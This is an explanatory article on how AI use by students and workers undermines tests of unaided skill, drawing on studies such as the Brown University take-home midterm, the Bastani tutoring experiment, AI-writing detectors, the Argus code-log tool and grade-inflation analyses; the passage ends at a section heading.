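# Keeping trustworthy measurements of what people can do without AI

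## What is unaided competence, and why measure it when people can use AI?

Unaided competence is what a person can do on a task without help from an AI system. Schools grade it, licensing boards certify it, employers try to infer it from applications, and researchers compare machines against it. For most of the history of testing, nobody needed the word "unaided" because no readily available tool could write the essay or work through the case. Almost anyone has been able to get such a tool since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Aided performance is what a person produces on a task when AI help is available, and many scores that once reflected only the person's ability now reflect the person and an AI system together.

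Both quantities are worth knowing for some purposes. The trouble starts when someone records aided performance and reads it as unaided competence.

### The terms

A bookkeeper who reconciles a month of accounts with a spreadsheet but no chatbot shows unaided competence, since "unaided" here means without AI and ordinary tools are still allowed. The same bookkeeper working with a chatbot shows aided performance.

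Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A score on an accounting vocabulary quiz may be good evidence that a person knows the terms but weak evidence that they can reconcile accounts. Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from the standard literature on testing.

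Reliability is how consistent a test's scores are. In classical test theory, an observed score X is a true score T plus an error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, σ²(T)/σ²(X). If a bookkeeper scores 80 on Monday and 45 on an equivalent paper on Tuesday, the test probably has low reliability. A reliable test can still mislead. If the same half of a class uses a chatbot every week, the students' ranking will repeat from week to week, but much of it will reflect who used the chatbot.

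A signal is an observable fact that people use to infer a skill they can't see. For example, an employer who has never watched an applicant work may rely on a distinction in the bookkeeping exam. A supervised test is taken under observation meant to prevent outside help, such as reconciling a set of accounts in a hall with an invigilator and no phones. A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, used as a standard for judging an AI system. If forty bookkeepers solve 80% of a problem set on average, an AI system has to solve more than 80% to beat the baseline. A control group is the participants in an experiment who are meant to work without AI, such as bookkeepers who carry on as before while their colleagues try a new assistant.

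### Why unsupervised work used to be good enough

Homework, take-home exams and job applications never came with proof of who had produced them, but they were still usable as evidence of skill because good work was hard to produce without it. A weak student could pay a ghostwriter or get help from a clever relative, but that took money or an accomplice and carried some risk, so most essays probably came from the people whose names were on them. In economists' signalling models, a credential separates the able from the less able when it is harder for the less able to earn. Competent essays were harder for weaker students to produce, so they gave much of the assurance that supervision gives in an exam hall.

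Generative AI removes most of the effort of writing an essay. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a study of exam grades at a Norwegian university, describes it as a low-effort substitute for the planning, structuring and drafting that students used to do themselves. The finished essay may look the same as before, but it is weaker evidence of the writer's ability, because a student who lacks that ability can now easily hand in the same thing.

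### What the measurement is for

The oldest use of these measurements is certifying individuals. A pass in nursing or structural engineering is meant to show people who will never examine the candidate that he or she has at least the minimum competence. When scores are wrong, the harm is concentrated near the pass mark. The Norwegian study cites meta-analytic evidence that weaker students gain more from AI help than stronger ones do, so the extra marks go mostly to students for whom a few marks can turn a fail into a pass. The teacher of the next course then gets students who lack the prerequisites. Employers who notice may discount everyone's grades, including those of students who did the work.

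A newer use is choosing and checking the people who oversee AI, who are needed most when the system is wrong. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of skill formation among programmers, reports an experiment in which management consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely than those without it to solve a task beyond the model's abilities correctly. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that lawyers often struggle to evaluate AI answers to complex or unfamiliar questions because they do not deeply understand them, and that the problem is worst for juniors. If an organisation wrongly believes that its reviewers could do the work themselves, it is relying on a safeguard that does not exist, and its daily record will look fine until the AI makes a serious mistake. Unaided skill does not guarantee good oversight, however.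 Yao also cites a study in which experienced radiologists, as well as novices, made more misdiagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

Unaided human scores also serve as a baseline for judging AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), people working alone correctly answered 55.5% of questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% right. If one in five of the "solo" answers had secretly come from GPT-4o, the human average would have been 58.6%, and the gap would have shrunk from 15.5 points to 12.4. Such errors make an AI system that is ahead of people look closer to human level than it is, and if people in a control group secretly use AI, AI help looks less useful than it is. Even small errors can matter, because a few points often decide comparisons between people and AI.

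### The case for testing people with their tools

Many teachers and test designers think that unaided ability is the wrong target. They point out that accountants don't work without tools, and that an employer receives whatever the worker and the software produce together. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of AI-assisted work, therefore define their target as the difference a person makes to the joint product. They borrow Gavriel Salomon and colleagues' 1991 distinction between effects *with* a technology, which are what a person achieves while using it, and effects *of* it, which are what the person can do afterwards without it. In most jobs, employers pay for the effects with the technology.

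Test designers also have good reason to make a test resemble the job. Work-sample tests, in which candidates do a piece of the actual work, are among the better predictors of job performance. On this view, an exam that bans the tools people use at work measures them under conditions they will never face again, and may well reject the candidates who would have done the job best.

The calculator is the usual precedent. Peh and colleagues recount that research through the 1980s found that using calculators alongside traditional teaching did not harm pupils' paper-and-pencil skills, except in grade 4. Fears about calculators had been mostly wrong. The SAT, the American college admission test, began allowing them in 1994, and few people now would call a physics exam invalid because candidates did not do long division by hand.

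In *The Wrong Test*, Cardoso-Silva (2026), who teaches data science at the London School of Economics, argues for observing how students use every resource they have, including AI, instead of testing them alone. The argument draws on a 1999 paper by the learning scientists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz, who called the standard exam "sequestered problem solving" and thought it missed most of what education does. They had asked fifth graders and college students to plan the recovery of bald eagles. Neither group produced an adequate plan, so a solo test would have failed both. But when asked what they would want to find out, the children wondered how big eagles are, while the college students asked about ecosystems, historical threats and the kinds of specialist the job would need. The college students' schooling had prepared them to learn, which a solo test cannot detect. Cardoso-Silva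 adds that nobody would judge a new teacher by testing her recall of her training; they would watch her teach. Cardoso-Silva concedes that observing students this way takes many more staff hours and does not claim to know how to do it at scale.

### The reply

The calculator precedent is weaker than it looks. A calculator does a computation its user has chosen, whereas an AI system will often take the question as printed and return a complete answer. Peh and colleagues consider this difference decisive, even though they want aided performance tested. Test makers also did not allow calculators indiscriminately. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national survey of pupils' attainment, sorts its mathematics questions by whether a calculator is irrelevant, optional or necessary. And the evidence that calculators were harmless came from testing pupils' paper-and-pencil skills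 without them.

AI tools are also sometimes unavailable, or give wrong answers in the same confident prose as right ones. Someone then has to do the work or at least notice the error. It is hard to tell from AI-assisted work whether a person can do that. Yao describes two learners, one who lets the AI do the practice and one who practises with its help. Both may hand in the same polished program, and the difference in their skill appears only when they work without the tool.

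The best-known evidence comes from a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in the autumn of 2023. The working paper, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, sets out the design. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered some 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book, closed-laptop exam on closely matching problems. Only the practice period differed. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions:

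- Control classes practised with their textbook and notes.
- "GPT Base" classes had a chat interface to GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT.
- "GPT Tutor" classes had the same interface with safeguards. Its hidden instructions contained the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told the model to give hints and withhold the answer.

| Condition | Practice score (0 to 1) | Exam score without AI (0 to 1) |
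|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 (+48%) | 0.27 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 (+127%) | 0.32 (no significant difference) |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked the control classes last, but on the exam they did as well as the GPT Tutor classes and better than the GPT Base classes. Practice scores also understated the differences between individual pupils, because AI help narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, and the full gap returned on the exam. Pupils misjudged their own results too. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

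Bastani and colleagues looked into why pupils who had practised with GPT Base did worse on the exam. When they gave it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If those errors had misled the pupils, exam scores should have fallen most on the problems that matched the ones GPT Base got wrong, but mostly they did not. The likelier explanation is that pupils relied on the chatbot instead of thinking the problems through. The exam came minutes after the practice, so it measures what pupils learned in one session and cannot show a lasting loss of skill. GPT-4 in 2023 was also poor at maths by present standards. A stronger model would raise the practice scores, making them even less informative about the pupils' own ability.

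Larger but less controlled data support the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied ALEKS, a mathematics platform whose placement test some American students take under supervision and others take unsupervised. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were much harder to give to one. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. The supervised estimate is imprecise, with an interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall, but it is still difficult to explain without AI why the odds moved in opposite directions.

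AI use does not always weaken people's own skills, though. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz describes an experiment in which law students who used AI to synthesise legal materials surprised the researchers by doing better later, when they had to apply the rules without it. Yao reports a three-month trial with patent lawyers in which AI improved the drafting, but in a later task without AI only the senior lawyers beat the control group. The juniors showed no average gain, and their scores were more often either good or poor. These mixed results strengthen the case for measuring unaided competence, because if AI sometimes builds skill and sometimes replaces it, we can't tell much about what people can do alone from the fact that they used AI.

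### Does skill without AI predict performance with it?

There would be much less to dispute if the people who do well without AI were reliably the ones who do well with it. Employers who care only about aided work could then rely on a supervised test without AI, and everyone else could rely on a test that allows it.

Riedl and Weidmann have the most direct evidence. Their 667 participants answered questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. The correlation between estimated ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Most participants answered only three questions alone, which is little evidence of their ability. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. This higher figure may well be more accurate, but it still leaves more than half of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. Skill at solving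 problems alone still helped people when they used AI, but only about half as much as it did without AI. In their analysis, performance with AI also depended on how well people worked out what the AI knew and wrote prompts to suit, and people who were good at this were not reliably better at solving problems alone.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) found a link of similar size among programming students. The researchers asked 100 students to build small web applications by describing them to an AI system, without seeing the code. The quality of the result correlated 0.39 with scores on a conventional computer science test and 0.29 with writing skill. The computer science score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. So knowledge of programming helped even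 when students couldn't see the code, although it accounts for only about 15% of the differences between their results.

The evidence suggests that aided scores predict unaided scores less well than unaided scores predict aided ones. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people played a board game with and without AI advice, and those who did better with the advice tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which most of them could buy hints. Forecasts based on the middle period overestimated how fast people who had used hints would later place items correctly, by about 6%, and slightly underestimated the speed of those who had not. The bias was modest, and the two groups may have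 differed from the start because people chose whether to use hints. The hints were also a narrow kind of assistance, and there is no obvious limit to the overestimate when a system can do the whole task.

People's unaided skill therefore gives a rough indication of how well they perform with AI, but it is hard to judge their unaided skill from their aided performance. An organisation that needs to know either should measure it directly.

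### Which one to measure

Whether to measure unaided competence depends on the decision the score will inform. It should be measured when the person would have to do the task or catch the error if the AI were absent or confidently wrong when the result matters. This applies to clinicians who sign off AI readings of scans. Yao reports that endoscopists' detection rates without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. It also applies to pupils learning algebra, because they will have to know it for next year's mathematics. Human baselines and control groups require unaided work too, because a comparison with AI means little if the people in them also used AI.

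If the tool will be there and its mistakes are cheap or easy for someone else to spot, aided performance is the better target. A firm hiring someone to write product descriptions that an editor will read has little reason to care how the applicant writes with the laptop shut. It does have to make sure that it is testing the applicant. Peh and colleagues show what happens otherwise. Let F be the chance that a candidate can do the human part of a question, and c the chance of passing by a lazy route such as pasting the question into the AI and sending back the reply. A candidate who cannot do the human part falls back on the lazy route, so the chance of passing is

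P = c + (1 − c)F.

When c is near 1, everybody passes and the score measures the AI. When c is one half, a question gives only a third of the information it otherwise would about candidates whose F is one half, so the test needs three times as many questions for the same precision. They therefore propose running the lazy strategies on every question before any candidate sees it, and again whenever the model changes.

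Some jobs fall under both headings. A junior lawyer, for example, will draft with AI every day but must also defend the draft to a client or a judge. For such work, Peh and colleagues let candidates use AI, then lock the finished piece, switch the AI off and ask the candidates short questions about what they submitted. The researchers cite a precedent from before ChatGPT, in which teachers questioned programming students about their code. About a third of the students struggled to explain it, including many whose programs had passed every test.

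## How does AI break a test, and can anyone tell from the results?

A test is useful because it ranks people roughly by skill. When some of them submit an AI system's work, their scores no longer depend on their skill, and the ranking becomes less accurate. Simple algebra shows how quickly this happens.

### A simple model

Suppose an honest student's score is

X = m + θ + ε,

where m is the class mean, θ is how far the student's skill lies above or below the average, and ε is luck on the day. Skill has a standard deviation of s across the class, and luck has a standard deviation of e. A student who outsources the work to an AI system scores m + g whatever their skill, so g is the gap between the AI's score and the honest mean. Let a share p of the class outsource, for now without regard to skill.

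Scores still move with skill among the honest students, so the covariance of score and skill is (1 − p)s². The variance of the scores is (1 − p)(s² + e² + p × g²), and its last term comes from the distance between the honest scripts and the outsourced ones. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between score and skill:

r = √(1 − p) × s / √(s² + e² + p × g²).

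The example uses s = 10, e = 7 and g = 25, which would fit a class that averages 70 without AI and an AI system that scores 95. A teacher can't observe skill directly, so the table also gives the correlation with a later supervised test that measures the same skill and is equally affected by luck.

| Share outsourcing | Correlation with skill | Correlation with a later supervised test | Rise in class mean |
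|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 12.5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 20 points |

Even a few students cheating with AI can make test scores a much worse measure of skill. When a tenth of the class has AI take the test, the correlation between scores and skill falls from 0.82 to 0.65. The mean rises by only 2.5 points, which a teacher would attribute to a slightly easier test. Most of the drop in correlation occurs because the AI scores much higher than the average student. If it scored no better than the average student, the correlation would fall only to 0.78.

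However, students probably don't outsource at random. Everyone who outsources gets the same score, so weaker students gain more from it. Suppose half the class outsources as before, but this half is made up of 70% of the below-average students and 30% of the above-average ones. The correlation between scores and skill is then 0.07 instead of 0.33. If every below-average student outsources and nobody else does, the correlation is −0.46, and an employer looking for skilled people would do better to hire those with low scores.

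A second take-home paper would not expose the problem. If the same half of the class has AI do both papers, and skill doesn't affect which students are in that half, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.89, compared with 0.67 when all students do both papers themselves. This correlation is the usual check for reliability, so the test would look more reliable with the cheating than without it.

Real cases are less tidy than this model. Some students use AI for one question, or edit what it gives them, so their scores still partly reflect their skill. AI systems also make mistakes. But the model is still a reason to look for a second test taken under supervision and compare each student's two scores.

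### The Brown midterm

A class at Brown University produced this comparison, unplanned, in the spring of 2026. Roberto Serrano, an economist who had taught there for 34 years, normally gave in-person exams in his advanced course on welfare economics and social choice theory. In December 2025 a shooting on campus had killed two people and wounded nine, including two of his students. Serrano told Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, that many students were still too traumatised to sit in a classroom, so he made the midterm a take-home exam for the first time. It was closed-book on the honour system, and students had eleven hours to complete a paper he had designed to take two.

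The course usually drew about 30 students, but this time 86 enrolled. Serrano later wondered whether the take-home format had attracted the extra students (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*). On past midterms, the class average had ranged from about 65 to 80. Serrano made the take-home midterm harder because students would have more time, but the average was 96 and about 40 papers were perfect.

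The scripts also looked odd. One question had a short, direct proof, but dozens of students gave the same convoluted argument by contradiction, and ChatGPT gave that argument too when the graders asked it the question. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that he also found that students who often studied together had handed in identical papers that lost points on the same questions (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*, 2026).

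Serrano told the class what he had found and announced that the final would be a three-hour, closed-book exam in person. If its grades roughly matched the midterm's, the midterm would stand; otherwise he would void it and count the final for 80% of the course grade. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of these 27 students had perfect midterm scores.

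The 59 students who stayed had averaged 95.7 on the midterm. They averaged 48.8 on the final. No previous final in the course had averaged below 65. Nineteen students failed, even though Serrano had lowered the pass mark to 40, and three scored zero. Only one student improved. The top score was 95, from a student who had also scored 95 on the midterm.

Serrano voided the midterm and said publicly that at least 50 of the 86 had used AI. Brown's academic code committee called the episode "a wake-up call" in a note to him, and in July a university spokesman said Brown was looking into it. Online, people proposed more innocent explanations. A timed exam in a hall is more stressful than a long day at home, Serrano might have set a tougher final, the unusually large class might have had a different mix of students from earlier years, and almost any change in near-perfect scores will be a fall.

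### What the paired scores show

We can't tell from the averages which of these explanations is right, because too much changed between the two exams. The final was supervised, gave students three hours instead of eleven, counted for most of the grade, and required them to sit in an exam room a few months after a shooting. It may also have been harder. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) therefore compares each student's scores on the two exams, using anonymised pairs of scores for the 59 finishers that the news site Inside Higher Ed had published.

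Most of the innocent explanations, such as anxiety or a harder exam, should lower everyone's score by a broadly similar amount and leave the strong students ahead of the weak ones. To see what that would look like, Topaz and Bahl simulated classes with a model much like the one above, in which each score is ability plus luck, cut off at 0 and 100. They assumed generously large effects: 20 points for the take-home format, 12 for a harder final and 6 for anxiety. They also removed 27 students from each simulated class of 86, to mimic the leavers.

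The two exams should then have correlated at roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but in the real class the correlation was 0.06. The changes in individual students' scores should have had a standard deviation of about 11 points, but the actual figure was 22.8, and the changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100. None of 2,000 simulated classes at the baseline settings matched the real one on either measure.

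That comparison depends on a model, so they also ran a permutation test, which doesn't. The test randomly shuffles the final scores among the students, which removes any real link between the two exams, and then recalculates the correlation. After 100,000 shuffles, the middle 95% of the correlations lay between −0.25 and 0.26. The actual correlation of 0.06 is well inside that range, and about 65% of shuffles produced one at least as far from zero, so the test gives no evidence that students' scores on the two exams were related.

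A statistical test on 59 students can miss a weak correlation. Topaz and Bahl found that this one would detect a correlation of about 0.16 only 23% of the time, but would detect one of 0.41, the lowest value that the innocent explanations predict, 93% of the time. So the midterm may still have measured a little about the students, but probably much less than an honest exam would have.

The researchers then made the innocent account as strong as they could by replacing their guesses about anxiety and difficulty with whatever shift in scores reproduced both class averages. Even then, fewer than 1% of simulated classes looked like the real one unless luck dominated the exam scores, with ability accounting for less than 41% of the variation. When the researchers fitted this account directly to the data, luck accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in exam scores in the best-fitting version.

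In other simulated classes, some students really did improve between the exams while others fell behind. Even when these changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is very large for a few weeks of one course, only 2 of 300 simulated classes matched.

### How unsupervised tests behaved before AI

Earlier comparisons of supervised and unsupervised tests make it hard to believe that an exam at a selective university could be two-thirds luck. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Diana Steger and colleagues, which covered 49 studies and more than 100,000 test takers. People scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision, mostly on tasks whose answers were easy to look up. In the few studies that tested the same people both ways, the two scores correlated at 0.58. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* points out that the original studies did not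 report whether the tests measured the same thing in both settings, which weakens this evidence.

The pandemic allowed a larger comparison within courses. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, studied nearly 2,000 students who took supervised exams in person early in 2020, then unsupervised exams online after their university closed its classrooms. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.59. Chan and Ahn concluded that unsupervised online exams could assess learning validly, and that cheating had been either uncommon or ineffective.

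Philip Newton objected in a published letter that year. According to Topaz and Bahl's summary, he pointed out that the online scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher overall and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions, which suggested that students had cheated. Chan and Ahn (2023) argued in *Reply to Newton* that a higher average is easy to correct with a harder paper or a higher pass mark, and that the correlation matters more.

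Chan and Ahn were right that a uniform rise in scores does little harm. But a correlation of 0.59 can't show that cheating was rare unless we know how strongly two supervised exams in the same courses would have correlated. In the simple model, two honest exams correlate at 0.67, and if only about 5% of the class outsources, the correlation falls to 0.59. Students' own accounts suggest that cheating was common. Newton and Essex's 2024 review of surveys found that 54.7% of students admitted to cheating in online exams during the pandemic, up from 29.9% before it.

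Both findings can be true if cheating in 2020 was common but not very effective. A student with a search engine or a helpful friend had to find the right page, understand it and adapt it to the question, and better students were better at that too. A student whose AI system answers a whole proof question does not need the same understanding. The Brown scores are consistent with this change, but they come from one course. Nobody has repeated the 2020 comparison across many courses with current models.

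### What the scores leave open

The results may not show how many of the students cheated. Topaz and Bahl fitted a mixture model of students with "coupled" scores, whose midterm and final marks both depend on their ability, and students with "decoupled" scores, whose midterm mark does not help predict their final mark. The best-fitting mix gave decoupled scores a weight of 0.965.

This does not mean that 96.5% of the finishers cheated. When the researchers resampled the 59 pairs and refitted the model, the weight ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. In simulated classes where nobody had any help, the average weight ranged from 0.16 to 0.85, depending on what else the researchers had changed. A model with only one kind of student, whose midterm and final scores are unrelated, fitted the real scores at least as well.

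The simple model has the same difficulty. A correlation of 0.06 between a take-home exam and a supervised one could mean that 96% of the class outsourced the take-home at random, or that half the class did, with 70% of the weaker students outsourcing and 30% of the stronger ones. Estimating how many students outsourced therefore requires knowing how outsourcing varied with ability, as well as how weak the correlation is.

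The scores can't establish the cause either. If the final had tested different material from the midterm, the correlation between students' scores on the two exams could have vanished without any cheating. Topaz and Bahl simulated this by giving each student a separate ability for each exam. When the two abilities were unrelated, 41% of simulated classes had a correlation as low as the real one and score changes at least as widely spread. That share fell to 10% when the abilities correlated at 0.25, and to under 1% when they correlated at 0.5. For different material to explain the scores, the exams would have had to share almost nothing, which is implausible when one professor wrote both for the same course. Topaz and Bahl know of no public account of the final covering different material, but nobody has published a question-by-question comparison.

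Collusion between students would produce the same scores as AI. The main evidence for AI is in the scripts, especially the roundabout proof that ChatGPT also gave. Together with the far higher marks on a harder paper, this evidence makes widespread use of AI on the midterm by far the most likely explanation, probably with some copying between friends. Serrano's figure of at least 50 students may be right, but the published scores don't confirm it. They don't show how the 27 students who left would have done on the final, and those students may well have included many of the heaviest AI users.

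None of this evidence shows which students cheated. An honest student can score 95 at home and 45 in the exam room after a bad night, and a student who cheated on the midterm can study hard and do well on the final. Of the 59 students who stayed in the course, 56 had scores more than ten points apart, so punishing large drops would have meant punishing nearly all of them. Topaz and Bahl refused to publish a suspicion score for each student because readers would mistake it for evidence. They observe that Serrano's remedy, voiding the midterm for the whole class, applied to the exam rather than to individual students, and that statistical evidence of this kind can help assess an exam's quality but can't establish any one student's guilt.

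### Can software recognise AI writing?

A disciplinary committee has to decide about one person, so many universities have turned to detectors, programs that estimate whether an AI system wrote a text. Topaz and Bahl review the evidence on them. In 2023 Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested fourteen detectors and found that overall accuracy was below 80%. The detectors misclassified about a fifth of AI-written texts as human-written. That share rose to about half when someone had edited the texts or run them through paraphrasing software.

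Detectors have since improved. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2026) compared four of them on 160 documents, divided equally among human writing, AI writing, mixtures of the two, and AI writing that software had disguised as human. False positives were rare, and one detector did well even on the disguised texts. The researchers still advised against using detectors as the only evidence when the stakes are high.

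Their test was also too small to establish the false-positive rate. Forty of the 160 documents were human texts, and a detector could get all 40 right and still have a true rate of up to about 7%. The difference between a 1% rate and a 5% rate matters a great deal. Suppose AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 scripts. A detector that catches 80% of those 100 makes 80 correct accusations.

- With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 honest scripts. Of the 89 accused students, about 10% are innocent.
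- With a rate of 5%, it flags 45 honest scripts. Of the 125 accused, 36% are innocent.

The result also depends on how common cheating is. If AI wrote half of the scripts, the 5% detector would make 400 correct accusations and 25 false ones, so only 6% of the accused would be innocent. Acting on a detector's results can therefore be safe when cheating is common but reckless when it is rare, and the teacher usually doesn't know how common it is. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest student who hands in 20 essays over a degree has an 18% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent.

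Detectors' errors are probably not independent, because detectors respond to a person's style. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the eighth graders' essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays. Newer detectors may be fairer, but a low average error rate does not prove it. If a detector has a 1% error rate overall and makes nearly all its mistakes on the tenth of students who write in a second language, the error rate for those students is close to 10%.

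Many universities have no settled way to respond to a flag. Some months before Serrano's midterm, a former member of Brown's academic code committee told The Brown Daily Herald (*Guilty or not guilty*, 2025) that the committee had no standardised way of handling AI use.

### Watching the work being made

It is hard to tell from a finished essay or program how someone produced it, but a record of the drafts can provide much more evidence. Some writing and programming tools can log every keystroke. A person who types an answer normally starts, stops, makes mistakes and goes back, whereas pasted text appears all at once.

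Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, used a coarser record of this kind in a large C programming course at Purdue University. Students there work on the university's server, which saves a copy of their code each time they compile and test it. Argus, the researchers' program, goes through all of these copies and adds up a suspicion score from several kinds of clue:

- features of the C language that the course had not taught and the assignment did not need, but that AI systems often use;
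- unusual comments, including some that mention an AI model by name because the student copied too much;
- a very short time between the first version and the last;
- bursts of at least 30 new lines, at a rate of 15 or more a minute.

The researchers ran Argus on six spring classes that the same instructor had taught with similar assignments. The average suspicion score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before ChatGPT. It was only 1.8 in 2024, then rose to 4.2 in 2025 and 11.9 in 2026. The low scores from before ChatGPT suggest that Argus rarely flags ordinary student code as AI output.

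The suspicion scores also came to predict results on supervised written exams. Their correlation with exam scores was slightly positive in 2020 and close to zero in 2022 and 2023, then fell to −0.24 in 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026. By 2026, students whose homework looked most like AI output tended to do worst when they had to write code by hand. This supports the claim that Argus detects a real signal. It does not show that AI made them worse programmers, because students who were already struggling had more reason to use it.

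In 2026 the staff also reviewed by hand the work of the 300 students with the highest scores, plus anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. Three reviewers judged each case separately and then had to agree, giving students the benefit of the doubt. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm, or 46%. Flagged students averaged 61.9% on the exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. The amount of use seemed to matter, since students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, while those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

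Human review removed some errors. Reviewers found too little evidence to pursue four of the 150 highest scorers. Some of the bursts were text that students had copied from the assignment sheet, and some of the untaught code came from people who had clearly programmed before. Each reviewer spent about eight hours on the work, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student, compared with more than 10 minutes without the tool. That workload is manageable for one course, but 1.5 minutes is a short time for a judgement that may start a misconduct case.

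Nobody knows how often the reviewers were wrong, because the researchers did not apply the manual review to the older classes. If they had mixed in some programs from 2022 without telling the reviewers, the share flagged would have been a direct estimate of the false-positive rate. The 46% figure is therefore best read as the share of students whose work convinced three careful reviewers that they had used AI. As an estimate of actual AI use, it could be too high or too low. It probably misses students who asked the AI for beginner's code and typed it in slowly.

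Argus may also become less sensitive as AI use spreads. To avoid penalising code that an assignment calls for, it gives less weight to features that are common in the class. If nearly everyone used AI, the features typical of AI code would be common too, and Argus would give them less weight. Older tools have already failed to detect AI use. MOSS, a widely used program that compares students' code for copying, found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment in the same 2026 class, because students who each ask an AI system for a program usually get different ones.

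Dropouts also hide some of the problem. In 2026, the Purdue students who left after the first midterm had an average suspicion score of 19.5, compared with 11.4 for those who finished. As with the students who left at Brown, those whose unsupervised work was most doubtful often didn't take the final exam, so comparing only the students who finished probably understates how far homework scores have diverged from ability.

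## How far have university grades and coursework stopped showing skill?

The Brown midterm shows how badly one unsupervised exam can fail, but we can't infer much about grades in general from a single course or from figures on how many students use AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that more than 80% of 634 students surveyed at one American college used AI for academic work, but some may only have asked it to explain a lecture.

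Grades were also rising long before ChatGPT. Economists call this grade inflation when students' learning has not risen to match. At Harvard, for example, the share of A grades rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025 (Chirikov, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*). To find how much AI has contributed, researchers have to compare courses in which AI could do much of the graded work with courses in which it could do little. Three large studies have done so, and their findings differ on how much has changed.

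### Essay-heavy courses in Texas

Chirikov used public grade records from a large, selective research university in Texas, covering 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025. He had a language model list the tasks in each course's autumn 2022 syllabus, then measured the course's AI exposure as the share of those tasks that current AI can do well. Writing and coding tasks counted as exposed. The university published those syllabi three months before ChatGPT came out, so instructors could not have designed them in response to it.

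His method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of A grades rose by 10 points in essay-heavy courses after ChatGPT and by 4 points in courses without essays. Whatever raised grades everywhere, such as lenient marking after the pandemic, should account for 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 are the estimated effect of AI. As an equation, the share of A grades in a given course and year is

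Y = α + λ + β(Post × Exposure) + ε,

where α is the course's usual level, λ is the change common to all courses that year, Post is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before, Exposure runs from 0 to 1, and ε is noise. So β is the extra rise in a course made up entirely of writing and coding, compared with a course that has neither. The method works only if the two would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Nobody can check that directly, but Chirikov found no sign that they were drifting apart before 2023.

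He estimates β at 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 19. That is about 30% of the 2022 share of A grades, which was 44%. The average grade rose by 0.12 on the four-point scale.

Few courses consist entirely of writing and coding, though. The average exposure was 0.24, which implies a gain of about 3 percentage points in a typical course. The actual share of A grades across these courses rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

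Most of the new As seem to have replaced A-minuses and B-pluses, while the share of Ds and Fs barely changed, so grades within a course bunched more closely at the top. The result applies mainly to writing, since only 7% of the courses had any coding tasks and the estimate for coding alone is too imprecise to be useful.

### Did students learn more, or hand in better homework?

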